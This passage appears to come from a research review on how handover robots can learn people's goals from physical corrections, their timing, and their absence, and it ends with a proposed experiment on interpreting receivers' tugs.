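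The timing of a correction may also be informative. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people to compare what a robot can learn from its behaviour before and after an intervention. The corrected movement was especially useful for inferring people's goals, and the robot's behaviour beforehand was useful for predicting when they would step in. Wang and Fitzgerald assume only that people prefer the corrected movement to what the robot was about to do, because a correction may be acceptable without being ideal. Likewise, a receiver who presses a mug down until it is just low enough to take may not have moved it to their ideal height.

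But an early push doesn't necessarily mean strong disapproval. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) cite their earlier finding that people tend to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. They also found that timing helped a robot guess the goal at the start of a correction but added little about its precise limits. In a handover, timing might help the robot tell that the person wants the mug somewhere else, but not exactly how high.

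The absence of a push is even harder to interpret. Turning one's wrist is usually easier than moving a robot's arm, so many receivers will adapt without correcting the robot. People also can't express some wishes by pushing. If the gripper covers a mug's handle, for example, moving the arm won't free it. A version of Ngui's method might help. The robot would keep its gripper still while the person took the mug out and put it back the way they wanted to receive it. Only the mug's position in the gripper would change, so the robot could learn about its grasp without confusing it with height or distance.

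An experimenter could measure how often receivers' tugs are corrections by adapting a method from Marra's study, in which people said aloud when they began pulling to take a box. Receivers could also say when they were trying to move the item or objecting to how the robot held it. The experimenter could then test whether the forces alone distinguish these three meanings, first for people whose recordings had trained the robot and then for new receivers.
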